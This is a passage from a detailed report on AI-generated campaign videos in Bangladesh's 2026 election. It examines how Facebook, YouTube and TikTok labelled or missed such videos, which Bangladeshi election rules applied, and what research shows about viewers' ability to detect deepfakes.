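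### What uploaders had to declare

Without a readable signal, the label depended on the uploader. Meta requires a label on digitally created or altered photorealistic video. One of its examples is a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market, which is very similar to the video of the old man in the market who promised his vote to the BNP. Meta last updated the help page containing this rule in early 2026, possibly just after the videos in Dismislab's count appeared. But the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes the same requirement in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), its decision on a video from June 2025.

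Meta's rule for paid political ads is even more explicit. Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose* reports that advertisers must declare any digitally created, realistic-looking person who does not exist. The rule doesn't cover ordinary posts.

Before the rules changed in May 2026, YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* required uploaders to declare any realistic-looking scene that never happened. One of its examples, a video that makes hospital workers appear to turn away sick patients, names no real person, so the rule clearly covered invented people as well as deepfakes. YouTube exempted unrealistic scenes, such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. The video of a monkey asking for votes might have qualified, so a missing label on YouTube didn't always mean the uploader had broken the rules.

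TikTok's guidelines from September 2025 required clear labelling when AI "is used to realistically depict people or scenes", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms. The guidelines also banned AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance, so TikTok could have removed the fake police survey even if it had a label.

Under the rule that TikTok (2024) published in April 2024, uploaders could disclose AI-generated content with their own clear caption, watermark or sticker instead of TikTok's label. If TikTok still accepted these in January 2026, a video with "made with AI" in its caption would have complied. Abrar and Islam found no AI disclaimer on the 50 TikTok videos but don't say whether they looked for such notices.

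A video of a realistic invented voter therefore needed a label on all three platforms. This was easy to do, since the uploader only had to select an option before posting. YouTube promised that declaring AI use would not reduce a video's audience or stop it from earning money. But an uploader who wanted viewers to believe the village woman was a real voter had an obvious reason not to declare it.

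The penalties probably did little to encourage disclosure. YouTube threatened to remove videos or suspend channels from its revenue-sharing programme only if uploaders consistently failed to disclose. Meta told the Oversight Board that it penalised uploaders only after repeated failures and only when a case reached its specialist staff. It might then limit the distribution of their posts or temporarily suspend some account features. Meta had not published these details, so a page administrator in Bangladesh could not have known what the penalty was.

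### Facebook's labels probably came from uploaders

Meta told the Oversight Board that it could automatically identify and label only still images. The Board first reported this in *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale*, a June 2025 decision about a recording from an election in Iraqi Kurdistan, and repeated it in March 2026. A video could get the "AI info" label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or, in rare cases, Meta's policy staff stepped in. Yet Meta tells users on its help page that its systems label content when they detect AI signals, without limiting this to still images.

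The labelling rate of roughly 40% on Facebook therefore probably reflects how often uploaders declared their use of AI, and is weak evidence of how well Meta can detect it. This would also explain why Abrar and Islam found labelled and unlabelled AI videos on the same page. An administrator may have declared AI use one day and not the next, or several people may have run the page.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) counts over 130 million Facebook reels on which users saw an "AI info" label during 29 days in October 2024. It is hard to believe that people voluntarily disclosed AI in that many short videos. Some reels consist of still pictures, though, and Meta may automatically label content from its own AI tools. A few of the labels in Dismislab's count could have the same explanation.

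Meta has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for realistic media likely to deceive the public on an important matter. "High Risk AI" is for cases with reliable signs of AI. A false police survey three weeks before an election might well have qualified, but only Meta's policy staff can apply these labels, and only after a person has reviewed the post.

Posts rarely get that far. The video in the Board's March decision supposedly showed missile damage in the Israeli city of Haifa and had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's systems never prioritized it for human review. One system did send it to outside fact-checkers, who never rated it because Meta sends them more posts than they can check. Meta's policy staff looked at the video only after the Board had taken the case, and decided it was too late for a label to matter.

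Meta has also labelled copies of the same recording inconsistently. In the Iraqi Kurdistan case, two politicians seemed to discuss rigging the vote, less than two weeks before the polls. Meta labelled some posts of the recording but not the one a user had appealed. In its reply, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), Meta said it had begun applying the high-risk label to identical copies. This would help little with videos that supporters had trimmed or given a new logo, and not at all until someone at Meta had labelled a first copy.

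### What YouTube and TikTok could detect

YouTube could recognise at least some AI videos without the uploader's help. It was the only one of the eight platforms to disclose that The Washington Post's Sora video was synthetic. In Indicator's test a few months later, YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC. Only ten of the 181 videos on the seven Bangladeshi channels had a label, so most of the files probably had no readable metadata when uploaded, and most uploaders declared nothing.

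Google owns YouTube and makes Veo 3 and the SynthID detector. If most of the 181 videos were made with Veo 3, as those on the linked Facebook pages may have been, Google was hosting unlabelled videos that its own detector could probably have identified. Nobody has published a SynthID check of those 181 videos, and repeated editing may have damaged the watermark in some. But the finding in the Uttorbongo video shows that a check was technically possible at the time.

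TikTok began reading Content Credentials on images and videos from other companies' tools in May 2024, as TikTok (2024) announced. It repeated the claim in *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general. But it did not label the Sora video, even though the video's credentials were intact when the reporters uploaded it. Even a system that read Content Credentials perfectly would have missed a file that had lost them, so it isn't surprising that the 50 Bangladeshi videos had no labels.

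### Labels that only some viewers could see

Abrar and Islam viewed the same Facebook video in the main Facebook app, in Facebook Lite and on the website. The "AI info" label appeared only in the main app. They show one set of screenshots and don't say how many videos, phones or versions of the app they tried.

The 40% figure is therefore the share of videos whose label was visible in the main app, and the share of viewers who could see one was probably lower. If labelled and unlabelled videos averaged the same number of views, and a quarter of all views came through Facebook Lite or a computer, a label would have been visible in 30% of views. If half came that way, it would have been visible in 20%. No figures have been published on how Bangladeshis watched these videos, so the true share is unknown. The people who couldn't see labels may often have been those with cheaper phones and the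 least experience of AI video.

The gap also complicates comparisons between studies. A researcher who checked the same 576 Facebook videos on a computer would have found no labels. In June 2025, Toma found none on the 70 Facebook videos she checked. If she used a computer and the gap already existed, some of those videos may have had labels she couldn't see.

YouTube may have had a similar problem. YouTube said on its help page that labels would appear on phones and tablets "for now", usually in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. It also said it might add a more prominent label to the video player for sensitive subjects such as elections. Abrar and Islam write instead that uploaders had to add this label themselves. They don't say which device they used to check YouTube. If they used a computer, they may have missed some labels, in which case the true unlabelled share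 would be lower than 94%.

TikTok also has a lighter app, TikTok Lite. Abrar and Islam cite an earlier investigation by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and AI Forensics, a group that studies platforms' algorithms. The investigation found that TikTok Lite left out labels for AI-generated content shown in the full app, as well as warnings on graphic videos and dangerous stunts. Dismislab's finding on Facebook was therefore at least the second case of a company giving users of its lighter app less information.

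Labels can be easy to overlook even in a full app. AI Forensics found that TikTok uploaders' disclosures were often hidden among long lists of hashtags and descriptions. Platforms may also read an AI signal without showing users a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped create the C2PA standard, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

### Label tests in other countries

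Journalists and researchers found missing labels well beyond Bangladesh. The table gives the results of four tests.

| Test | Material | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video, posted on eight platforms | 1 of 8 (YouTube) |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 of 516, or 33% |
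| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
| AI Forensics | Posts with AI imagery found through search | TikTok about half, Instagram 23% of 13 posts |

Indicator and The Washington Post uploaded material they had just generated to see whether the platforms would detect it. AI Forensics, like Dismislab, looked at what other people had posted, so its rates combine automatic labels with uploaders' own disclosures. Its Instagram figure represents only three labelled posts.

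Facebook's 40% looks better than it should beside Instagram's 14% in Indicator's second test. Meta owns both platforms, but the Bangladeshi uploaders could declare their videos, whereas Indicator was testing automatic labelling. The Washington Post's video is the only direct test of Facebook among the four, and Facebook did not label it.

YouTube labelled about 6% of the AI videos from the seven Bangladeshi channels, compared with about 50% in Indicator's second test. Indicator's test files came almost straight from the AI tools, whereas the Bangladeshi makers had usually edited theirs. Indicator also found that labelling depended on which tool made the file and which device uploaded it. In Indicator's October test, TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. If the two Bangladeshi TikTok accounts used other tools and disclosed nothing, a labelling rate of zero would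 be expected from that result.

The platforms also failed to label AI content in English-language tests, so these results don't suggest that labeling was unusually poor in Bangladesh.

The companies offered little explanation. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok would not comment on the record about Indicator's first test, but did not dispute the findings and said privately that labelling would improve over time. Google did not reply to Indicator, but its spokesperson Christa Muldoon told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were one part of the company's approach and that adoption would take time. Abrar and Islam's article includes no response from the platforms.

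### What the companies did for the election

Missing labels were part of a wider problem with the platforms' preparations. The EU Election Observation Mission concluded that the global companies "appeared ill-equipped or not committed" to protecting reliable information during the election. Only TikTok had a formal agreement with the Election Commission and offered support specific to Bangladesh.

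TikTok met the Election Commission in advance and pledged to keep election misinformation off its platform, according to Dhaka Tribune's *TikTok pledges full support to EC to combat election misinformation*. On 27 January it launched an Election Center in its app, with voting instructions, advice on spotting false news and links to the commission's website. DigiBangla Tech's *TikTok Launch In-App ‘Election Center’ in Bangladesh* (2026) reports that company representatives also announced a Bangladesh election task force and said AI labels were mandatory. No one from the commission appeared at the event, and the commission had not yet commented on the partnership. The launch came twelve days after Dismislab's study period ended, so it could not have affected the count.

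The EU observers reported that Google provided no support specific to Bangladesh and had no partnership with the country's fact-checkers. They thought Meta's shortcomings did the most damage because so many Bangladeshis use Facebook. Meta had no dedicated election centre, worked with only three fact-checking organisations and otherwise responded to routine government takedown requests. Its automated moderation also handled posts that mixed Bengali, English and slang poorly. The observers found more than 100 Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters" that mostly spread invented stories portraying Hindu and Christian men as sexual predators, and Meta did not remove them.

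In January, representatives of Meta and TikTok took part online in a UNESCO workshop in Dhaka, where they explained their rules and reporting tools to more than 20 civil-society organisations. MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO Dhaka brings together digital platforms, civil society* (2026) notes that Digitally Right, Dismislab's owner, helped organise it. The discussion covered AI-generated content, so both companies had heard local concerns about it before the vote.

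Amnesty International criticised Meta more over violence than over AI. *Meta’s content moderation delays risk fuelling real-world violence* (2026) cites the mob attacks on the offices of The Daily Star and Prothom Alo on 18 December 2025. Threats against both newspapers had circulated on social media for months, and Bangladeshi authorities had reportedly warned Meta about its delays in handling calls for violence. Amnesty wrote to Meta on 10 February to ask how it was assessing the risks, and later requested figures on its Bangla-language moderators. Meta replied that it could not answer within the two weeks Amnesty had allowed. The letter was sent two days before the vote, so even a prompt answer would have come too late to change much.

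### Changes to the rules after the election

In its March 2026 decision, the Oversight Board urged Meta to build better detection for video and audio, apply the high-risk labels far more often and let users see Content Credentials wherever they exist. Meta "welcomed" the decision, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*. The Board can order Meta to label a particular post, but Meta can reject its broader recommendations.

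TikTok replaced its guidelines on 24 September 2026, as a notice on its *Community Guidelines* (2026) had announced the month before.

YouTube changed the most. In *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), it announced that from May it would automatically label videos when its systems detected substantial use of photorealistic AI, even if the uploader hadn't declared any. It also moved the label from the description to just below the player on longer videos and onto the picture on Shorts, its short vertical videos. By October, YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* listed C2PA metadata and the company's own detection systems among the triggers for an automatic label.

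The new system can work even when the uploader doesn't disclose AI use or the metadata is lost, so it could catch many videos like those on the seven Bangladeshi channels. YouTube gave no accuracy figures when it announced the change, so it is unclear how many it would catch. Uploaders can also switch off automatic labels they consider mistaken, except on videos that have C2PA metadata or were made with YouTube's own AI tools.

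## What Bangladeshi law prohibited and how it was enforced

Bangladeshi law banned false and misleading election content through an amendment to the main election law and a new code of conduct. It apparently did not require labels on AI-generated campaign videos. Throughout the campaign, officials warned against the misuse of AI, but it is unclear whether they punished anyone for an AI-generated video.

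### Article 73A and rule 16

The Representation of the People Order of 1972 governs parliamentary elections. The interim government amended it by an ordinance gazetted on 3 November 2025, according to the news agency report *RPO (Amendment) Ordinance* (UNB, 2025). Rahman (2025) quotes one of the additions, Article 73A, in *How misinformation threatens next election*. A week later, the Election Commission gazetted a binding code of conduct for parties and candidates. Abrar and Islam give English versions of its two most relevant rules, 16(b) and 16(g).

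| | Article 73A | Rule 16(b) | Rule 16(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone | Not stated | Parties, candidates and people acting for a candidate |
| What it bans | Making or spreading false or misleading content, with or without AI | Using AI dishonestly in any election matter | Making or spreading false, misleading, biased, hateful, obscene or defamatory content, with or without AI |
| Intent required | To harm a candidate's reputation, influence the result or damage the election's integrity | "Dishonest intent" | To mislead voters or damage someone's reputation |

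Article 73A applies only to people who act "knowingly", which protects those who share a fake because they believe it. Another clause covers using bots, fake accounts or synthetic media to spread false information against rival candidates, parties or the Commission.

The article applied from the formal notification of the election until the results were gazetted. UNB's *Bangladesh Polls* (2025) reports that the Commission announced the schedule on 11 December, and Bonik Barta's *EC directs candidates to submit election expense statements by March 15* reports that the results were gazetted on 13 February. All the videos in Dismislab's January count therefore fell within the period. The videos Toma collected in June 2025 predate both the article and the code.

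A breach of Article 73A is a "corrupt practice", punishable under Article 73 of the Order. Before the amendment, the penalty was two to seven years in prison and a fine, and bdnews24's *RPO amendment brings new provisions for polls, fugitives barred from voting* (2025) lists no change to it. Breaking the code is a much lesser offence, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison and a fine of 150,000 taka (about €1,050). UNB notes that the old maximum fine was 50,000 taka. *EC issues electoral code of conduct banning posters, drones in campaign* (2025), from the state news agency BSS, gives the same current maximum. A candidate can also lose the right to stand.

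News reports sometimes confuse the code with the Order. Rahman gives "up to six years" for breaking the code, probably a slip for six months. Prothom Alo attributes wording from rule 16(g) of the code to the Order. The distinction matters to anyone accused because the maximum sentence under the code is six months, while the minimum for a corrupt practice under the Order is two years.

### "Dishonest intent" and an apparent contradiction

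Mollick, the Commission's spokesman, interpreted "dishonest intent" as mainly the spreading of false information. That makes rule 16(b) easier to apply, because officials can look for a false statement instead of guessing at motives. But his explanation doesn't bind a court, and "mainly" allows for other kinds of dishonesty. Rule 16(g) is broader. Its list includes "biased" content, which describes most campaign material, so only the requirement of intent keeps the rule from covering ordinary political advertising.

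Abrar and Islam write that the law did not prohibit AI in political campaigns. The EU Election Observation Mission writes that people used AI to mimic organic support "although prohibited by law". Both statements can be true because the Order and the code ban misleading content meant to sway voters, but not AI itself. A party could use AI to illustrate a manifesto or animate its symbol, but dozens of invented supporters arguably mislead people about how popular a party is.

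Neither Article 73A nor the two rules mention imitating public support, and the observers don't cite a provision for that remark. The remark is an interpretation of the law, and it may not be true of all 173 of their videos.

### Three videos under the rules

It seems that neither Article 73A nor the code would have prohibited the video in which a village woman says she loves the scales if the uploader had labelled it as AI-generated. The woman makes no factual claim about any candidate, and the label would have told viewers that she isn't a real voter.

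Without the label, her words are the same, but viewers may think she is real. The video is probably still lawful on Mollick's reading, because she makes no false claim. A prosecutor could argue that the whole video is "misleading" under Article 73A, since its maker knew she was synthetic and hoped to win votes by passing her off as real. This fits the article's wording quite well, but an anonymous page administrator's intent would be hard to prove. Omitting the label was not an offence in itself, though it would help the prosecutor as evidence of deception.

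The deepfake of Samiran Dewan withdrawing in Khagrachhari is a much easier case because it made a false statement about a real candidate. Anyone who knowingly made or spread it to influence the result would be guilty under Article 73A, and a label wouldn't make the statement true. Md Abdul Alim, a former member of the commission on electoral reform, had asked in a January interview with Prothom Alo what would happen if an AI video claimed that a candidate had withdrawn.

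Some of the January videos may also have broken the ban on campaigning before 22 January, though Alim said the law was unclear about whether people could campaign online before the Commission allocated the symbols.

### No duty to label

Neither Abrar and Islam nor Jyotirmoy Barua, the Supreme Court lawyer they consulted, identified a legal duty to label AI content. Article 73A and rules 16(b) and 16(g) contain none. A Banglanews24 (2025) summary of the code, written before the code was gazetted, lists a requirement to fact-check all content before publication. That would require a campaign to check its claims, but not to disclose how it made a video.

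The Commission amended the code on 29 January, two weeks before the vote, and could have added a label rule then. The changes described in UNB's *EC changes polls code a week before elections* instead relaxed the limits on loudspeakers and on the contents of voter slips.

### Supporters who act alone

The administrator of three of the 21 pages in Dismislab's count claimed to act out of personal conviction. If that is true, rule 16(g) probably did not apply, because it covers only parties, candidates and people acting on a candidate's behalf. Rule 16(b) doesn't specify who must obey it, so it could in theory apply to anyone. But it is part of a code for parties and candidates, and BSS's *EC directs strict adherence to social media conduct rules for Nat'l Polls* (2026) describes rule 16 in terms of candidates, their agents and people acting for them.

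Article 73A begins with "Whoever", so it applies to independent supporters. A candidate's own media team could receive a small fine under the code for posting a video. If a volunteer posted the same video, the only available charge may have been corrupt practice, which is far heavier.

Pages with no declared party link are common in Bangladesh. *Bangladesh's election code of conduct falls short of addressing digital risks*, a commentary in The Business Standard, cites Tech Global Institute research on Facebook accounts that shared party content. About 81% of the accounts sharing pro-Awami League content did not give the party's name or affiliation, compared with 36% of those sharing pro-BNP content. The commentary calls for laws against bots and fake accounts. Article 73A restricts both but doesn't require pages to disclose their political ties.

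### Warnings and takedowns

In a televised address on 12 December, the Chief Election Commissioner, A M M Nasir Uddin, warned that AI-made misinformation was increasing every day and promised action under the law. On 23 December, the Commission discussed the problem with the officials running the election. The army also issued a warning on 14 January, and the Commission again expressed concern on 20 January.

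Around 19 January, Prothom Alo wrote that it knew of no action against anyone. The interim leader's press office referred the newspaper to the information technology ministry. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who ran the ministry, said the ministry had opened four email addresses and a hotline for complaints and was processing the reports. Jamaat's publicity chief said his party had raised the misuse of AI with the Commission several times and was not satisfied with the response.

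On 27 January, Shish Haider Chowdhury, a senior official at the ministry, said that Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and other platforms had removed about 29% of the content that the authorities had reported over the previous month, according to DigiBanglaTech's *NCA Flags Election Misinformation as Platforms Take Down 29% of Reported Content* (2026). A team of 21 at the National Cyber Security Agency looked for false or harmful posts around the clock and sent them to the telecoms regulator, which reported them to the platforms. On the night of 26 January, the team had found an AI-generated video featuring Muhammad Yunus, the interim leader, that falsely claimed there would be no voting.

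The 29% covers rumours, hate speech and other harmful posts as well as AI-generated videos, so it isn't a removal rate for AI content. Chowdhury gave no totals, so the percentage doesn't show how many posts were involved. Two intelligence agencies and a police branch also reported posts, often the same ones, and he didn't say whether the figure counted duplicates.

The other 71% doesn't prove that the platforms were negligent either, because they judged each report by their own community standards. Some of the posts they left up may not have broken those standards, and some may have been legitimate criticism.

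The government published nothing about its takedown requests during the campaign, so outsiders couldn't check them. The Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 required the government to publish information on blocked or removed content, get a tribunal's permission within three days of a removal, and restore the post if the tribunal refused. The EU observers found that officials weren't applying these safeguards. The ordinance doesn't require anyone to notify people whose posts are removed, and it provides no appeal.

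The legal grounds for a takedown order were threats to national integrity, security or public order. The fake video about Yunus might qualify, since a rumour that the vote had been cancelled could cause unrest. Removing a video of an invented shopkeeper complaining about unpaid meals would be harder to justify on any of these grounds.

### Fines, but perhaps none for AI videos

On 4 February, the Commission wrote to the returning officers, who administer the election locally, telling them to enforce rule 16. Mollick told AFP that the Commission was also working with Meta and had set up a unit to monitor social media. He said in TRT World's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (2026) that when the unit found harmful and misleading content, it immediately announced that the content was fake. These announcements may have helped voters, but they did not penalise anyone.

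Local Electoral Enquiry and Adjudication Committees were responsible for punishing violations. According to EU observers, they dealt with more than 510 violations and disputes, mostly by issuing warnings, fined at least 55 people and referred 15 cases to the police. The observers don't separate AI cases from illegal banners or loud rallies, so these totals could include a few AI cases. DigiBanglaTech's *AI, Misinformation and the Ballot*, written before the vote, describes no strict enforcement of the ban on deceptive AI content.

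The observers found that the committees lacked the technical means and capacity to enforce Article 73A. A local official can measure whether a loudspeaker exceeds the 60-decibel limit. But to punish the maker of an AI-generated video, a committee would have to show that the video is synthetic, find out who runs an anonymous page, and prove what that person knew and intended. Facebook would probably hold much of the evidence, and Article 73A places no obligations on platforms.

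### Labels, bans or public education

Barua told Abrar and Islam that the law was unclear and that the Commission should have explicitly ordered disclaimers on AI content. In late January, he thought the Commission still had time to do so for the rest of the campaign.

The main advantage of a label rule is that officials would only have to establish whether AI made a video, without judging an opinion or proving dishonest intent. The rule would therefore cover the unlabelled video of the village woman, which the existing bans may miss. But many uploaders were already ignoring the platforms' own label rules. A legal duty would change little for anonymous pages unless the authorities could identify the people behind them.

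A ban makes more sense for a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, which can do serious damage within hours. Singapore has a narrow ban on publishing, boosting or sharing deepfakes of election candidates between the formal start of an election and the close of polling, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025), a law firm's summary. A similar law in Bangladesh would have covered the deepfake of Dewan but not the videos of invented voters.

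Broader bans risk prohibiting satire. One AI-generated video showed the NCP candidates Hasnat Abdullah and Sarjis Alam dancing shirtless in lungis, the wrapped cloth that many Bangladeshi men wear. The candidates' supporters and opponents might disagree about whether the video is a joke or character assassination, which rule 16(g) forbids.

Others had more confidence in public education. The photojournalist Sudeepto Salam told Rahman that the government should run awareness campaigns and that Bangladesh needed more fact-checkers. Jasmine Tuli, a former Election Commission official, told AFP that people lacked the awareness to check what they saw. Education restricts nobody's speech, and it can help with videos from abroad that Bangladeshi law can't easily reach. But it is slow, and a villager who knows about AI may still not recognise a convincing fake.

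Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told AFP that free AI tools had made sophisticated fakes easier to produce. Labeling rules and bans both become harder to enforce as more people make videos.

The EU observers recommended that the law instead place duties on the platforms. These could include special measures around elections, regular reports on content moderation and more openness about how algorithms work. Supervising a few large companies is more practical than pursuing thousands of page administrators. But a government that keeps its takedown requests secret could use stronger powers over platforms to suppress criticism, so the reporting duties would need to apply to officials too.

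### Label rules in India and the European Union

India's election commission ordered parties and candidates to label AI-generated campaign material in October 2025, before the state election in Bihar. According to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025), the label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image, appear prominently at the top of the screen in a video, and come within the first 10% of an audio recording.

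An Indian label is part of the image itself, so it would remain visible in Facebook Lite or on a computer, where Dismislab found that Facebook's own label disappeared. It would also survive most reposting, though someone could crop it out.

Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reports that the order applies beyond the Bihar election, to all general elections and by-elections until further notice. Parties must also keep records of their AI-generated material and remove misleading AI content from their official channels within three hours of learning about it. The three-hour limit for parties dates from the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024).

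In April 2026, the Indian commission repeated the label rule and added that parties must disclose who produced the content. It also called for action within three hours of a platform being alerted to misleading or unlawful AI content, according to News On AIR's *Election Commission urges responsible use of social media during ongoing elections* (2026). Under that deadline, a complaint made in Khagrachhari at 11 a.m. on polling day would have required action by 2 p.m., two and a half hours before voting ended.

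But India's label rule has much the same gap as Bangladesh's code. It covers parties, candidates and their campaign representatives, so a supporter who runs an unofficial page on their own could probably ignore it.

Abrar and Islam write that the EU's AI Act requires a disclaimer on artificial images, audio or video in any political campaign. Article 50 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies beyond politics, but it requires people who use AI to disclose that images, audio or video are artificial only when they are deepfakes. It also requires companies that make AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, after Bangladesh voted.

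The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A fake video of Samiran Dewan clearly qualifies. The village woman does not resemble any particular person, so it is debatable whether her maker would have to disclose anything. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which might cover a volunteer but perhaps not an administrator whose pages earn money.

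### Policy since the election

In Bangladesh, an ordinance lapses unless parliament approves it within 30 days of first meeting. On 6 April 2026, the new parliament passed a bill to make the interim government's changes to the election law permanent. Article 73A probably survived, because a special committee of all parties had agreed to accept the ordinances as they stood, according to BSS's *JS passes a number of Bills* (2026). A little doubt remains because Jago News' *RPO, Voters' List Amendment bills passed in JS* (2026) names five of the articles the bill changed, but not 73A.

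Parliament passed the Cyber Security Bill four days later, on the last day allowed, as Dhaka Tribune's *91 bills passed in parliament to convert ordinances into laws* (2026) reports.

On 8 July, the information minister, Zahir Uddin Swapon, told parliament that the government had launched two projects against the misuse of AI and deepfakes. BSS's report of his answer, *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026), does not name the projects or explain what they would do. He said the government's existing staff could not cope with digital threats. He also mentioned new agreements with China, partly aimed at sharing Chinese knowledge and technology in AI.

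The Election Commission also wrote new codes for local elections. Daily Observer's *EC prohibits microphones, AI-generated campaign in UP polls* (2026) describes a July draft for village-level councils with tighter rules on AI content and higher penalties. The final codes, gazetted on 6 September, ban using AI for misinformation, character assassination, fake news and hate speech. Prothom Alo's *Posters banned again in local elections, social media campaigning permitted* mentions no duty to label AI content, so the Commission seems to have kept its approach from the parliamentary election.

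On 1 December 2026, the army again warned of AI-generated falsehoods about it on social media. According to bdnews24's *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026), the army was trying to identify the people responsible and advised the public to check suspicious videos for inconsistencies in picture and sound.

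## Whether the videos changed beliefs or votes

None of the groups that counted AI-generated videos before the election measured whether watching them changed anyone's mind. The strongest evidence about their influence comes from experiments in other countries, and the rest comes from comments under the videos and the election result. The experiments suggest that many people can't recognise such videos, and that a fake video can affect what viewers believe about a stranger even when they are warned first. But they can't show how many Bangladeshi votes the videos changed.

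### Comments under the videos

Abrar and Islam read the comments under two of the videos, one showing the village woman who loves the scales and the other showing the old man in the market. One viewer called the woman "little sister" and praised her understanding of religion. Another called the old man "uncle", thanked him, and urged everyone to vote for the sheaf of paddy. Abrar and Islam took such comments as a sign that many users believed the videos were real.

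That may be right, but a BNP supporter who suspects that the old man is AI-generated can still thank him, because the comment also spreads the party's message. Both commenters also seem to have already agreed with the video's message, so even if it fooled them about the speaker, it probably didn't change their votes.

Bubun and Ayon describe a more mixed response. One video, in which a Hindu character says Hindus will vote for Jamaat this time, drew 2,700 comments. Most seemed positive, but many appeared to come from bots. Some users, including a verified user who wrote "AI Video", warned the others. The reporters saw both praise and warnings on other pages, but did not publish how many commenters seemed convinced, sceptical or automated.

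Commenters are also a small and unusual part of the audience. Prothom Alo reported that the video of the one-armed woman had just over 1,200 comments and nearly a million views, or about one comment for every 800 views. The video of the man in army uniform had about one for every 400. People who comment on political videos probably care more about politics than those who scroll past. A page's administrators can also delete comments that call a video fake.

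The comments show that some viewers recognised the AI without help from a label. They probably also show that others didn't, but we can't tell from them which group was larger.

### Surveys

In January 2026, Prothom Alo wrote that nobody had researched how many people had watched such videos or what percentage of viewers believed them. The national survey of news habits predated Veo 3, so it doesn't answer either question.

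A useful survey would show a random sample of voters some real and some AI-generated interviews, without saying that any were fake, and then ask about the speakers. Asking people whether AI videos had influenced them would work less well. Simon and Altay (2025) point out in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that people tend to think propaganda and misinformation affect others much more than themselves. A poll that asked Bangladeshis whether AI videos influence "voters" could therefore find widespread alarm even if the videos had little effect.

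### What the election result can show

Pro-Jamaat accounts posted the most AI-generated videos, but Jamaat lost the election with less than a third of the vote, while the BNP won half. The videos may still have won Jamaat some votes, because we don't know what the result would have been without them.

If the videos persuaded 1% of the roughly 76 million people who voted, or about 760,000 people, to switch from the BNP to Jamaat, the BNP's lead would have been nearly 21 points without them instead of the actual 19. Nobody could detect an effect of that size from the result alone. The videos could also have reduced Jamaat's vote, if enough people recognised them as AI-generated and resented the deception.

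A small effect could still decide a close seat. An average constituency had about 250,000 voters, so if 1% of them switched from one leading candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 5,000 votes. Beauty Begum, the independent whom a deepfake showed withdrawing in 2024, lost by fewer than 3,000. A false withdrawal would also affect only one constituency, where it could shift much more than 1% of voters.

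Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain looked at more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and identified AI interference in 19, according to Government Technology. They compared election results with what opinion polls had predicted and found no clear sign that the interference had significantly changed results. This method can detect a large effect, but it could miss one of a point or two because polls are often wrong by more than that. A poll taken late in the campaign also includes the effect of any videos people have already seen.

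Comparing constituencies would be more informative if Facebook disclosed where the views came from. But a pro-Jamaat page probably gets most of its views in places where Jamaat is already popular, so a match between views and votes wouldn't prove that the videos changed votes. Researchers would need to know how people in each place intended to vote before the videos appeared. They could interview the same voters several times during a campaign, or run an experiment in which randomly chosen people see the videos.

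### Whether people can recognise AI-generated video

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that people often can't tell current AI video from real footage. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real and half made with Veo 3 and two other tools. Participants judged 60% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did best with clips in which AI had animated a still picture, recognising 79% as AI, but recognised only 43% of clips made from a written description, the method the makers of the Bangladeshi videos typically used with Veo 3.

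Those clips showed historical scenes, film and media content, and natural environments. The students Shykula and colleagues tested did about as badly with Veo 3.1 clips of one person speaking, which are closer to the Bangladeshi videos. Shamim Reza, a professor of mass communication at Dhaka University, told Prothom Alo that such videos might influence young people more because they rely more on social media. The students' results suggest at least that being young and educated offers little protection.

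Runway, which makes AI video tools, reported that people were 57.1% accurate in its own test, and 58% to 65% accurate on clips that showed faces, hands or human actions. Runway has an interest in showing that its videos look real, but its results are similar to those of the academic studies.

*Real or Synthetic?* (2026), by contrast, found that 36 observers reliably identified AI-generated clips. The difference may come from the task. The observers chose between two clips in each trial, so they could compare them. A Facebook user sees the clip of the old man in the market without a genuine one to compare it with.

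The participants in these tests also knew that some of the clips were fake, so someone scrolling through Facebook without that warning would probably miss more. But a Bangladeshi viewer could hear the full soundtrack, read the comments and perhaps recognise a page known for AI videos. The experiments make it likely that a large share of viewers took the invented voters for real people, but they don't provide a percentage for Bangladesh.

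### Whether fake videos change opinions

Viewers can believe that a speaker is real without agreeing with what the speaker says. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment with invented political stories. Among people who read a story as text, 6% later falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% for a homemade audio or video deepfake and 25% for a better one from a paid service. But the deepfakes had only a modest effect on political attitudes, and for one of the two stories they had none.

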